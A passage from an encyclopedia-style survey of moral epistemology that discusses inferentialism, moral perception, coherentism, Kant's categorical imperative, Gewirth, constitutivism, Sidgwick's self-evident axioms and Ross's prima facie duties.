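- **Conceptual autonomy:** non-moral claims never entail a moral claim because of the concepts involved.
- **Metaphysical autonomy:** moral facts never reduce to non-moral facts.
- **Epistemic autonomy:** non-moral beliefs on their own never justify a moral belief.

Premise 2 is the thesis of epistemic autonomy, which does not follow from logical autonomy. If I know you are leaving in a fortnight, I have all the justification I need for believing you are leaving in more than a week, though the first claim does not entail the second by logic alone. Epistemic autonomy could be true even if metaphysical autonomy is false. Many physicalists think that pain is a physical state but that nobody could justify every belief about pain from beliefs about the physical world. A moral naturalist could say the same about wrongness.

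Conceptual autonomy is more closely connected with premise 2. Aaron Zimmerman argues that if it is a conceptual truth that people ought to keep their promises, someone who knows she has promised is justified in believing that she ought to keep her word, even if she has never thought about the general principle. But this assumes that there are moral conceptual truths that justify beliefs, and Quine's and Moore's arguments and Prior's "tonk" example all give reasons to doubt that.

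### Inferring a moral belief from the facts

Sparks, Kieran Setiya and Declan Smithies reject premise 2 without appealing to definitions. Their view, moral inferentialism, holds that non-moral beliefs can justify a moral belief on their own. For example, you see that an old man has collapsed and is in pain, and you conclude that you ought to help him. Sparks thinks this inference is fine as it stands, and that philosophers distrust it partly because they confuse justification with entailment. Wet streets can justify the belief that it rained last night, even though someone could have hosed them down.

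William Frankena argued that when we infer that an act is wrong because it injures someone, we rely on a hidden moral premise that injurious acts are wrong. Sparks replies that hardly anyone believes this without exceptions. If we weaken it to "injurious acts are pro tanto wrong", people who think that some punishments are permissible because they injure the offender will still reject it. "Other things being equal, injurious acts are wrong" is easier to accept, but we still have to ask what justifies it and what it adds to the belief that this act is injurious.

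Sparks also uses a story by Lewis Carroll. Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises: things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing. He wants the Tortoise to conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion. Achilles then gets him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another conditional premise, and so on forever. We must therefore be able to make some inferences without a further premise to license them, but it doesn't follow that moral inferences are among these. Frankena's defenders can say that an inference needs a linking premise when its conclusion contains a word, such as "ought", that isn't in the premises, although "this is red, so it is coloured" seems to be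 a counterexample.

In the central example of *Moral Knowledge by Deduction* (Smithies 2022), which comes from Gilbert Harman, you see some teenagers torturing a cat for fun. Smithies makes the bolder claim that you can deduce that they are doing something wrong, without a general principle about cats. The entailment comes from supervenience. If these teenagers are acting wrongly, so is anyone who does the same thing in circumstances that are alike in every non-moral way. Smithies also offers some evidence that you are making an inference. If an expert you trusted told you that the teenagers were only acting in a play, you would no longer be in a position to know that they were doing anything wrong. We should expect this if your moral belief depended on your belief about what they were doing.

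Most cases are less simple than torturing a cat for fun. "My friend broke a promise" does not entail "my friend did something wrong", because he might have broken it to rescue a drowning toddler. We could add "and he had no good reason", but that is a moral premise. We could try to list every good reason in non-moral terms, but the list would never end. Smithies answers that we often know more than we can list. You can know that there are no elephants, gorillas or waterfalls in your office, and you could continue the list indefinitely. Similarly, you can know that none of the circumstances that would excuse your friend were present.

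A necessary connection between premise and conclusion isn't enough to make a deduction a source of knowledge. Sarah McGrath gives the example "this glass contains water, so it contains oxygen". The connection is necessary, as with "water is H₂O", but an ancient scientist who had no idea that water and oxygen were connected couldn't have worked it out by thought alone. Smithies therefore needs a special kind of entailment that passes the evidence for the premise on to the conclusion. An inferentialist has to explain why we are better placed than the scientist when we move from facts about cats to conclusions about what is wrong.

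Chudnoff raises a similar difficulty about the promise. Suppose someone infers "I ought to look after the dog" from "I promised to look after the dog", but only because she is disposed to infer that she ought to look after any dog she hears about. Her conclusion is true and her premise supports it, yet she isn't justified, because she is responding to the dog rather than the promise. Something must direct her inference to the features that matter morally. If only a further moral belief could do this, premise 2 stands. But a reliable sensitivity to promises might be enough, even without a belief about why they matter. Chudnoff leaves the question open. Backes (2025), in *Against inferential moral knowledge*, criticises the leading inferentialist accounts, constructs a new one designed to avoid their faults, and argues that it fails too.

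Inferentialism doesn't imply that moral knowledge is empirical. Smithies points out that we can reason from suppositions as well as from things we have observed. Suppose someone is torturing a cat for fun. Then they are acting wrongly. So if anyone tortures a cat for fun, they are acting wrongly. Since we only supposed the premise, the conclusion doesn't rest on observation, and Smithies counts it as a priori knowledge. In the same way, we might suppose that an act would make a stranger's life go better, infer that there is some reason to do it, and, if that inference is legitimate, conclude that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing.

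Ewing would have said that intuition is still involved, because he thought nobody can reason without intuiting that one step follows from another. Smithies rejects intuition as a separate source of evidence, but agrees with Ewing that some moral knowledge is a priori. To use inferentialism against both of them, an empiricist would have to explain why we can make the inference about a cat in front of us but not about an imaginary one.

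### Seeing and feeling that something is wrong

Premise 4, that only intuition can justify a moral belief immediately, is false if perception or emotion can do so. Harman described turning a corner and finding young people pouring petrol on a cat and setting it alight. He said you need not work anything out, because "you can see that it is wrong". This fits how the scene would strike most people.

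But we also say we can see that a neighbour is home when we see only her car. McGrath, who defends moral perception, pointed out that Harman's description does not settle what justifies the belief. Your belief that the act is wrong might rest partly on what you see and partly on what you already know about animals, pain and cruelty, even if you aren't aware of using that knowledge. If that background knowledge includes moral beliefs, we can ask what justifies them, and the regress continues. If it doesn't, we probably return to the inferentialist's question of how non-moral beliefs can justify a moral one.

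The experience is a counterexample to premise 4 only if it justifies the moral belief by itself. Some philosophers think that perceptual experience can represent more than colours and shapes, and that we are justified in believing what we seem to perceive unless we have reason to doubt it. On this view, if an act can look wrong, perception could directly justify the belief that it is wrong.

Chudnoff is doubtful. When you see a red traffic light, you are aware of what makes it true that the light is red. It may also look to you as if you should brake, but what makes that true includes the traffic laws, which you can't see. Whether the people with the cat are doing wrong may likewise depend on things you can't see, such as whether you have walked onto a film set. Smithies adds that if the scene were staged, you would have made a mistake, but your eyes would not have deceived you about wrongness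 in the way they might deceive you about a colour.

In *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, Väyrynen (2008) compares two friends who are wine experts. Greg, a winemaker, tastes for particular qualities and judges from them whether a wine is fine. Michael says he can simply taste fineness. It would be surprising if they knew that the wine was fine in two completely different ways. It seems more likely that Michael makes the same inference as Greg, but faster and without noticing.

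One reply is that moral training could change what a person is able to perceive without supplying premises for an inference. When somebody shouts to you at a loud concert, your brain uses their lip movements and your expectations to repair the sound, but you may still know what they said just by hearing it. Similarly, James Pryor remarks that your sunglasses affect what you experience without justifying any of your beliefs. Väyrynen thinks moral training could work this way, but that nobody has yet shown that we perceive moral properties. Werner (2016) argues in *Seeing Right from Wrong* that we do, but later suggested that perception is better suited to detecting that something is good or bad in some respect than to determining what someone ought to do.

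Perception also seems a poor model for deciding what to do. If you are wondering whether to leave the dog and go on your trip, there is no neglect to see, because you are judging an act that you may never perform.

Emotion does not have this limitation, since you can feel ashamed at the mere thought of leaving. But a case from Michael Brady suggests that emotions don't justify moral beliefs in the way perception justifies beliefs about traffic lights. Someone wakes up after a party feeling guilty about how she behaved, with no particular reason to distrust the feeling. She still doesn't immediately conclude that she behaved badly. She tries to remember what happened and asks herself whether it warrants guilt, whereas if she saw a red light, she wouldn't look for reasons to think it was red.

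Michael Milona replies that the woman in Brady's case is really asking whether she has reason to cultivate guilty feelings about the events she recalls. As Chudnoff says, this doesn't mean that the guilt itself justifies believing that she behaved badly. A better objection might be that Brady's case is unusual because she has forgotten the facts. If she remembers insulting the host, she may not need to investigate. But then her memory of the insult could justify her belief, and it is hard to say what the guilt adds. Emotions can still be useful if, as Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni think, they help us gather and combine the relevant information.

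Smithies has a more general objection. Someone's emotions could be so warped that, when he sees the teenagers torturing the cat, he feels that they are doing their duty. It is hard to believe that this feeling gives him any justification. Smithies concludes that emotions can be unjustified, and so can't be where justification begins. This is also a problem for Ewing, because someone could have equally warped intuitions. If the objection works, premise 4's account of immediate justification is wrong, not merely incomplete.

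*Making Moral Judgments on Adequate Grounds* (2025) offers another alternative to premise 4. It proposes that, under certain conditions, evidence for the non-moral facts that make an act wrong can justify believing that it is wrong, without inference or intuition. Chudnoff's question about the dog applies here too, since the believer must still respond to the facts that matter and not to others that happen to accompany them.

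### Beliefs that support one another

Coherentists reject premise 1. They deny that justification has to start anywhere, and think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together as a system. A judgement about the burning cat and a principle about cruelty can therefore support each other. The Cornell realists add that some moral beliefs are observations, so the system as a whole depends on experience.

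Werner raises the familiar "garbage in, garbage out" objection to coherentism. If someone starts with bad moral beliefs, making them more coherent may only produce a well-organised set of bad beliefs. A coherentist could fairly reply that a foundationalist who starts with bad intuitions is no better off, but this doesn't explain why coherence should make moral beliefs more likely to be true.

Nicholas Sturgeon, a Cornell realist, uses premise 2 to argue against premise 1. He accepts that ethics is autonomous but thinks that this is not unusual. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber can conclude that a proton has gone by, but only because she already has beliefs about particles that nobody can see. Similarly, we can't draw conclusions about people's minds from their behaviour without assuming something about minds. Sturgeon thinks the same is true of our beliefs about the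 past and the future.

The regress argument has a parallel about protons. If beliefs about observable things never by themselves justify a belief about unobservable things, and justification has to start somewhere, then either nobody knows anything about protons or somebody knows something about them without inference. Neither is plausible. Sturgeon concludes that we should give up premise 1, and with it the idea that moral knowledge needs a non-inferential starting point.

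Väyrynen answers that we have to look at each subject separately. Even if we can perceive that an act is wrong, it doesn't follow that we can perceive the future. And even if some moral principles are self-evident, that doesn't commit anyone to self-evident truths about protons. So intuitionists can explain how non-inferential moral knowledge is possible without accepting anything similar in physics.

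This answer doesn't fully address Sturgeon's point. If beliefs about protons are autonomous in the sense of premise 2, premise 1 still implies that some of them are justified without inference, whatever we say about ethics. A foundationalist would do better to deny that they are autonomous and say that physicists infer that protons exist because protons best explain what they observe. But then she must explain why we can't infer moral facts from non-moral ones in the same way. So Sturgeon's argument shows that a foundationalist can't take premise 2 for granted.

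Väyrynen thinks that intuitionism survives Sturgeon's objection, but that we should accept it only conditionally. The empirical version depends on whether we can perceive moral properties, and the a priori version on whether understanding a synthetic moral claim can be enough to justify believing it.

### Whether contingent moral truths can be a priori

Most a priorists think the regress of justification ends in general principles. Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, can't accept this because he thinks there are no true general moral principles. On his view, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count against it in another. But he still agrees with Kant that moral judgements are synthetic and a priori, though he denies that this makes them necessary or universal.

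In his example, someone is in distress, and you recognise that her distress is a reason to treat her gently. Your senses tell you about her distress. Dancy says that even when you have all the empirical information, you still have to determine which facts count as reasons and what they are reasons for, and your senses can't tell you that. You might remember that distress was a reason for gentleness on other occasions. But that only makes it probable that it is a reason now, and we can ask how you knew it on those occasions. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reconstructs the argument, which in slightly shortened form is:

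1. When you come to know a moral truth, either you rely on past moral experience or you don't.
2. If you don't rely on it, your knowledge is not a posteriori.
3. All knowledge is either a priori or a posteriori.
4. If you do rely on it, and the conclusions you drew in the past were a priori, your new conclusion is a priori too.
5. So your moral knowledge is a priori.

The entry gives a counterexample to premise 4. Suppose you have added many pairs of even numbers and worked out each time that the sum was even. You can't see why the sum of two even numbers should always be even, but you remember that it always has been, so you conclude that it always is. You knew each of the earlier results a priori, but your general conclusion is a posteriori because it rests on induction from past cases.

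Premise 2 also has a problem. Your belief that a traffic light is red doesn't rest on past experience, except for the experience you needed to learn the concepts. It is still a posteriori, because it rests on what you see now. Dancy could reply that recognising a reason goes beyond what you see in a way that recognising a colour does not. That may be right, but it is what he set out to show, and defenders of moral perception deny it.

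Dancy's example also seems to combine two pieces of knowledge. The first, that she is in distress, is empirical. So the most that could be a priori is the conditional claim that if someone is in distress in circumstances like these, her distress is a reason to be gentle. If "circumstances like these" covers every non-moral fact that could make a difference, supervenience implies that the conditional is necessary. If it omits some, you need to know that nothing in the situation cancels the reason, for example that she isn't pretending to be upset to manipulate you, and you can only learn that from experience. Kripke's example of the metre shows that there can be contingent a priori truths, but Dancy's example doesn't seem to be one of them.

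## Whether reason alone can produce a moral law

Dancy gives up the necessity and universality that led Kant to think moral judgements must be a priori. Intuitionists such as Moore and W. D. Ross thought that we recognise basic moral truths by insight, whereas Kant tried to derive the basic principle of morality from what it is to have a rational will. If he succeeded, thought alone yields a principle with definite content, and we don't have to rely on its seeming true.

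Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), begins with an idea he thinks everyone shares, that a moral law binds absolutely. "You ought not to lie" applies to every being that can reason, human or not, whatever it wants. Experience could show at most that people disapprove of lying, or that liars tend to regret it. We also can't learn what morality is by watching good people, because we must already have a standard to recognize them as good. Kant says this is true even of Jesus. Nobody can be sure that an honest act came from duty and not from hidden self-interest, but pure honesty in friendship would be a duty even if there had never been an honest friend.

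Kant thinks experience sharpens our judgement about where the moral law applies, but that the law itself must be a priori because it is necessary. Casullo found a gap in this inference. According to Chudnoff in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant fills the gap by holding that basic moral principles are rules of practical reason, the capacity to decide what to do by reasoning, and that we can know the rules of our own reason without observation, as we do in logic. Kant's argument therefore depends on whether moral principles really are rules of this kind.

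### From a rational will to the categorical imperative

Kant defines the will as the ability to act on one's idea of a law, rather than merely in accordance with a law, as a falling stone does. He calls the principle on which a person acts her maxim. Human beings do not always will what reason requires, so they experience its requirements as imperatives. A hypothetical imperative requires an action as a means to an end, as in "to bisect this line, draw two arcs". A categorical imperative would require an action whatever one's ends were.

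Kant thinks hypothetical imperatives are easy to explain. Geometers had to work out which arcs to draw, but it is analytic that someone who wills an end also wills, insofar as she is rational, the necessary means in her power. A categorical imperative can't work like that, because there is no prior end from which to extract it. It connects a rational will directly with a way of acting, and Kant thinks that this connection is not contained in the concept of a rational will. That is why he calls the principle synthetic. His route to its content is roughly this:

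1. A moral law binds every rational being, whatever that being wants.
2. A principle that depends on a desired end binds only those who have the end, since anyone can escape the principle by giving up the end.
3. So a moral law can't depend on any end that people merely happen to have.
4. Without such an end, all that a law can require is that our maxims have the form of a law, which is universality.
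5. So you ought to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will to become a universal law.

Bruce Aune and others have found a gap between steps 4 and 5. Someone could accept that our maxims must conform to whatever laws bind all rational beings, but hold that the only such law is to produce as much happiness as possible. Nothing has yet shown that these laws are the ones we *can will*. There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 excludes ends that people happen to have, but not an end that every rational being must have, and Kant himself goes on to argue that there is one.

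Even if we accept all five steps, they establish only what the moral law would be if there were one. Kant admits that he has not yet shown that duty is more than an empty concept. An error theorist can agree with him up to this point, just as she can agree that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is. In the last part of the book, Kant tries to show that there is a moral law by arguing that rational beings must regard themselves as free, and that a free will is subject to the moral law. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he called our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason" that needs no such proof. Scholars disagree about what he meant, but this position is arguably closer to the intuitionists' than his derivation suggests.

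### The lying promise

A man needs money. He knows he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. To find out whether he may make the promise, he applies the test in step 5:

1. He states his maxim: when I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I won't.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone in need acts on this maxim as if by a law of nature.
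3. In that world nobody would believe such promises. People would laugh at them.
4. So in that world he could not get a loan by promising to repay it.
5. He can't consistently will both to get money by a false promise and to live in a world where false promises get nobody any money. So he may not act on the maxim.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill objected that Kant never finds a real contradiction in the universal adoption of immoral rules, and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences. If Mill is right, Kant is relying on the good and bad effects that he claimed to set aside.

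But Kant distinguishes his question from whether the lie is prudent, and he is not predicting what this lie will cause. A single false promise won't destroy the practice of promising. The consequences in step 3 are imagined, and they matter because they would defeat the liar's own plan, not because they would be bad. So Mill's objection fails against this example. Step 3 does still rely on experience, though, because it assumes that people remember being cheated and grow suspicious. Creatures who forgot every broken promise might go on lending forever. If an argument with one empirical premise counts as a posteriori, our knowledge that lying promises are wrong is partly empirical on Kant's own account, even if the categorical imperative is not.

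Another objection is that the test has no content at all. It is usually credited to G. W. F. Hegel, but according to *The Original Empty Formalism Objection* (2021), Hermann Andreas Pistorius had already raised it in a 1786 review of the *Groundwork*. In *Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel praises Kant for seeing that we should do our duty for its own sake, but says that every action has some particular content and the bare idea of duty doesn't tell us what our duties are. Kant had discussed a man who holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it, and argued that if everyone in his position kept the money, there would be no deposits. Hegel sees no contradiction in a world without property, and argues that theft contradicts something only if we have already assumed that property ought to exist.

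Christine Korsgaard offers an answer to Hegel by reading Kant's contradiction as one between the universal law and the person's purpose in acting. A borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan need not believe that promising is a good institution. His plan relies on it, so he has supplied the assumption that Hegel said was missing.

### Maxims that the test seems to get wrong

Korsgaard's reading works best for wrongs that exploit a practice. Suppose someone kills a rival to get a job. Killing would still get rid of rivals even if everybody did it. Korsgaard replies that the killer wants to keep the job and enjoy it, which he could hardly do if anyone who wanted it might kill him. That may be right about him, but a man who kills out of hatred and doesn't care what happens to him afterward has no such further purpose.

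The test also seems to forbid innocent maxims. Someone plays tennis on Sunday mornings because the courts are empty while her neighbours are at church. If everyone did the same, the courts would be full and her plan would fail. Kantians usually reply that her real maxim is to play whenever the courts are likely to be quiet, changing her time if they fill up, and that everyone could act on this maxim.

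On this reply, the borrower can redescribe his maxim too. He could resolve to make false promises only on 4 June, and only to lenders with red hair. If everyone followed that rule, there would be too few lies to destroy trust in promises. A Kantian will say that he is deceiving himself, because he would have lied on 5 June as well, and the test applies to the principle he is really acting on. This seems right, but it makes the test depend on self-knowledge, and Kant thought that nobody could be certain of their own motives. The test is more convincing as a way of catching ourselves when we make exceptions for ourselves than as a way of sorting right acts from wrong ones. Kant observes that when we do wrong, we still want everyone else to follow the rule and only make an exception for ourselves.

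Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous*, considers a more ambitious defence based on Kant's claim that we must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means the capacity to set ends and act on reasons. This principle easily explains why killing out of hatred is wrong. It also explains why the lying promise is wrong, because the lender can't agree to a plan that depends on deceiving him. Allen Wood, who translated Kant's book, notes that when Kant later listed our ethical duties, he derived almost all of them from this principle.

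In Freyenhagen's reconstruction, the argument for the principle begins with the claim that only a good will has absolute worth. A good will requires autonomy, the capacity to act on principles that reason gives us and not merely on inclination. So this capacity is an end for every rational being, and so is humanity, which consists in it. But the same capacity makes an evil will possible. Kant says that self-control makes a villain more dangerous and more abominable, so he can't assume that whatever a good will requires is valuable wherever we find it. Freyenhagen answers that autonomy is part of a good will, not just a precondition of it. That still doesn't explain why we must respect the capacity in someone who uses it badly.

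Hegelians complain that "respect humanity" is too vague to guide anyone. Respect required different things in twelfth-century Japan than it does in twenty-first-century Sweden. Kantians can accept this, and Karl Ameriks points out that Hegel himself needed an abstract principle like this to condemn societies that kept slaves.

### Happiness and the duty to help

Kant uses "happiness" for a person's whole wellbeing and contentment with her condition. He denies that it is good without qualification, because it often makes people arrogant and an impartial spectator could take no satisfaction in the unbroken prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will. So he rejects the claim that wellbeing is the only thing good in itself. He relies here on a judgement that he expects his readers to share, rather than on a derivation from the categorical imperative.

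Kant also denies that happiness could be the basis of the moral law. Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say exactly what would make them happy. Wealth may bring envy and worry, knowledge may reveal evils that we can't avoid, and a long life may be a long misery. We would have to be omniscient to be certain. Experience can only give us advice about things that usually help, such as diet, thrift and politeness.

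This shows that a principle of happiness is hard to apply, but not that the principle is empirical. A utilitarian can say that we know a priori that we ought to promote happiness and learn from experience how to do it, much as Kant says that experience helps us apply his law. Kant's better argument is that advice about happiness binds us only because we want to be happy. That is plausible for my own happiness, but a utilitarian doesn't think my duty to make other people happy depends on my wanting to.

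Kant agrees that there is a duty to promote the happiness of others. He considers a prosperous man who harms nobody but resolves never to help anyone. Kant concedes that the human race could survive if everyone lived like this, and might even do better than it does when people talk about sympathy and cheat each other. So the maxim passes the part of the test that the lying promise failed. But Kant thinks the man can't *will* such a world, because he wants to be happy, will sometimes need help, and would be depriving himself of it.

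Mill's objection has more force here, because the contradiction depends on what the man wants. He may be proud, rich and willing to risk going without help. Kant himself remarks, in a footnote criticising the Golden Rule, that many people would gladly give up others' help if it excused them from helping. Kantians answer that no human being can be sure of managing alone, and that willing an end includes willing whatever means it turns out to require. But needing help does not by itself make it irrational to prefer a world without it.

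The principle of humanity gives Kant an argument that doesn't depend on wanting help. If other people are ends in themselves, he says, then their ends must also be mine, as far as possible. Freyenhagen adds that the duty covers only morally permissible ends, and that we have no corresponding duty to pursue our own happiness because we do that anyway. The result is close to the claim that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing. This claim has content beyond definitions and relies only on very general facts, such as that people have needs they can't meet alone. But it is no more secure than the argument that humanity is an end for everyone.

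### Gewirth on what every agent must claim

Alan Gewirth tried to reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anything has absolute worth. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he argued that all agents contradict themselves unless they claim certain rights for themselves and grant them to everyone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the agent's own point of view, and it goes roughly like this:

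1. I act for purposes that I consider worth achieving.
2. I can't achieve my purposes without freedom and wellbeing, so these are necessary goods for me.
3. So I must have freedom and wellbeing.
4. So other people ought not to interfere with my having them.
5. So I have a right to freedom and wellbeing.
6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. So every agent has the same right.

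Gewirth uses "wellbeing" to mean the conditions of successful action: life, health and food, protection from things like theft and broken promises, and resources such as education that enable people to do more. Someone could have all of these and still find her life going badly. He also thinks that the right is partly a right to assistance, so we must help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, unless helping would require a comparable sacrifice from us.

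Gewirth starts with the agent's own evaluations, so he isn't trying to infer an "ought" from an "is". The problem is the move from step 3 to step 4. A chess player who must keep her queen to win doesn't conclude that her opponent ought not to take it. Bernard Williams similarly objected that I can want others to leave me alone without thinking that any rule requires them to. Gewirth replies that if I deny having the right, I accept that others may leave me without freedom and wellbeing, and so deny that I must have them. But the "must" in step 3 expresses what I need. I can consistently think that other people violate no duty by attacking me, and still do everything I can to stop them.

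The move from my right to everyone's rights faces a dilemma. The right in step 5 is supposed to be prudential, meaning that I claim it to protect my own interests. If so, consistency requires me to admit that you have just as good a reason to claim a right to protect yours, but not that your interests give me a reason to respect your claim. If the right instead already gives other people moral reasons, then extending it to all agents is easy, but my needs alone don't justify my claiming it.

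*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* tries to close this gap by arguing that a prudent agent must identify with the role of an agent in general, not only with her own aims. But even if she must think about what any agent needs in order to know what she needs, an egoist can do that and still care only about herself. Beyleveld (1991) classified the published criticisms of the argument and checked them against a detailed reconstruction of it. He thinks resistance to the argument comes from misunderstanding its method.

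As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Gewirth's argument shows only that rational agents must *think* that all agents have these rights. Gewirth considers this enough, because he holds that what we ought to do is what we are rationally justified in thinking we ought to do. A sceptic might answer that a belief we can't give up without contradicting ourselves as agents could still be false.

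### Norms built into agency

Korsgaard grounds morality in the nature of action. On her view, a creature that is simply moved by its strongest desire isn't acting. To act is to make yourself the author of what you do, which you can do only by following a principle you identify with. She concludes that the principles of practical reason, including the categorical imperative, are conditions of being an agent at all. People can still act badly, just as a badly built house that lets in the rain is still a house. Her view is a form of constitutivism, the attempt to derive norms from what constitutes agency.

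David Enoch replies that we can always ask why we should be agents. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) explains the objection by comparing agency with chess. Anyone who wants to play chess has to follow its rules, but the rules give no reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists say agents must have. When Korsgaard tells him that he isn't really acting, he answers that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent".

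Ferrero thinks the comparison between agency and chess fails for two reasons. First, all other activities, including chess, are ways of exercising agency. Second, we can step outside chess to ask whether to play it, but asking whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. Even someone considering suicide is weighing reasons, and so is still using the capacity she may decide to end. So if the shmagent sincerely asks for a reason to be an agent, he is already one, and if he doesn't ask, he has raised no objection.

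This gives constitutivists a better answer to Enoch than anyone has to the anti-moralist, who uses different moral concepts, because people can change their concepts more easily than they can stop deliberating. But Enoch can reply that someone can be unable to leave a game without having a reason to play it well. For example, a prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to care about winning.

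Other constitutivists therefore look for a defence that doesn't rest on inescapability alone. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. That seems possible, since my headache can give me a reason to take an aspirin whether or not I have any reason to be a creature that gets headaches.

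None of these replies shows that the norms of agency are moral ones, and Ferrero deliberately leaves that question aside. Korsgaard distinguishes the requirement to act on some law from the requirement to act on laws that all rational beings could share. G. A. Cohen described a mafioso who lives by a strict code of strength and honour. He resists temptation, holds himself to his principles and is ashamed when he falls short, so it is hard to deny that he is an agent. Korsgaard argues that if he reflected far enough, he would find that he valued his own humanity. She also argues that reasons are by nature shareable, so he would have to value everyone else's humanity too. If "agency" includes this much reflection, morality may follow from it. But the mafioso can ask why he should be that kind of agent while remaining an agent in the ordinary sense.

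## Self-evidence and moral intuition

Intuitionists don't try to derive morality from the nature of agency. They think that some moral principles need no derivation, because a person who considers them carefully can see that they are true. The obvious worry is that people have been just as confident about principles that were only prejudices. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, a book he first published in 1874, laid down four tests for a principle that looks self-evident:

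1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with everything else that one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody who is equally likely to be right denies it.

Careful reflection is necessary because desire and familiarity can feel like insight. People tend to call whatever they want desirable, and a rule they have heard since childhood can seem to need no support. Sidgwick compares such rules with etiquette. A well-brought-up person sees what is polite as quickly as he sees what is right, and it takes some thought to notice that politeness has no authority beyond custom. We easily spot merely conventional rules in other people's morality, so we should expect to find some in our own.

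Sidgwick's test about disagreement also guards against overconfidence. If you deny what I affirm, one of us is wrong. If I have no more reason to suspect an error in your judgement than in mine, Sidgwick thinks comparing the two should leave me neutral, at least for the time being.

Hurka's *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology* (2014) points out that these tests fit badly with Sidgwick's description of self-evident knowledge as immediate. Someone who examines her motives, compares her beliefs and asks what other people think is doing more than seeing that something is true. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2014) explains, knowing a self-evident truth is different from knowing that it is self-evident. A child can know that if apples are better than pears, and pears are better than plums, then apples must be better than plums, without having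 heard of self-evidence. So perhaps the tests are only for people who want to know which of their convictions are self-evident.

Scholars disagree about how much Sidgwick relied on self-evidence. According to Skelton's *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (2010), John Rawls read Sidgwick as a coherentist who defended utilitarianism by showing how well it fits common-sense morality, while Peter Singer thinks Sidgwick based it on self-evident principles.

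### Rules that are too vague and axioms that are empty

Sidgwick thought that most rules of common-sense morality fail his tests. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but only while the rule is left vague. It is unclear whether you are still bound by a promise if circumstances have changed completely since you made it, and the person you made it to has died and can't release you. It is also unclear whether the gratitude you owe someone depends on how much she helped you or on how much trouble she took. We can add clauses to settle such questions, but the longer rule no longer seems self-evident, and people disagree about the clauses.

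Other principles, which Sidgwick called "sham-axioms", fail because they have almost no content. In "It is right to act rationally", acting rationally means doing what we see to be right. In "Give everyone his own", offered as a principle of justice, "his own" means whatever it is right for him to have. The Stoics taught that reason directs us to live according to nature, and when asked what that involved, they answered that it is natural for human beings to live by reason. These principles are certain for the same reason that "all murder is wrong" is certain, and they are no more useful to someone trying to decide what to do.

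So Sidgwick was looking for principles that are precise enough to pass his tests but not tautologies. He thought he had found three:

- **Justice:** if an act is right for me and wrong for you, there must be some difference between our cases other than the fact that we are different people.
- **Prudence:** I ought not to prefer a smaller good now to a greater good later, allowing for differences in certainty.
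- **Benevolence:** I ought to care about anyone else's good as much as my own, unless it is smaller or I am less able to know or achieve it.

Sidgwick saw that the principle of prudence could easily become a sham axiom, because "One ought to aim at one's own good" is a tautology if "good" means "what one ought to aim at". He avoided this by referring to a person's good on the whole and adding that when a good occurs does not, alone, affect its importance.

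Sidgwick inferred the principle of benevolence from two claims that he found self-evident. One is that, from an impartial point of view, nobody's good matters more than anyone else's. The other is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at some part of it. He found his principles of prudence and benevolence as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. But he said that "I ought to keep my promises", however true it might be, seemed to him to need some justification.

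Hurka thinks Sidgwick was much stricter with common sense than with his own axioms. The principle of justice may follow from the concept of rightness, and in any case people with very different moral views accept it. Hurka uses a case from Parfit as a counterexample to the axiom of prudence. You wake up in hospital with amnesia. Either you had a long and very painful operation yesterday, or you will have a shorter and less painful one today. You hope you had the long one, although that would mean more pain in your life as a whole. If this hope is reasonable, the timing of a pain can matter.

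The principle of benevolence has more obvious counterexamples, since it seems to permit killing an innocent person to give other people slightly greater benefits. Sidgwick claimed that a "plain man" would say without hesitation that it is wrong to pursue his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, but he gave no evidence for this, and Hurka finds it very doubtful. The axioms also fail the test of consistency. Sidgwick himself thought that the demand to pursue one's own greatest good contradicts the demand to pursue everyone's, and he never reconciled them.

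According to Hurka, Sidgwick's axioms seem evident only on a weak reading, the same fault Sidgwick found in common-sense rules. Most people will accept the axiom of benevolence if it means that, other things being equal, we ought to promote other people's good. But that reading doesn't support consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Sidgwick needs the stronger reading for that, on which nothing else counts, and many people reject it. The weak reading is close to the claim that everyone has some reason to promote anyone's wellbeing. So Sidgwick's argument may support that claim even if it fails to establish utilitarianism.

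### Ross's duties

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) built his whole theory from principles that hold only other things being equal. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you come across an accident. You ought to stop and help the victims. But the promise still matters, which is why you feel some compunction about breaking it and should make it up to your friend. Ross said you had a prima facie duty to keep the promise, though he disliked the phrase because it suggests something that only appears to be a duty. Philosophers now usually call it a pro tanto duty.

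Ross listed seven such duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and not lying;
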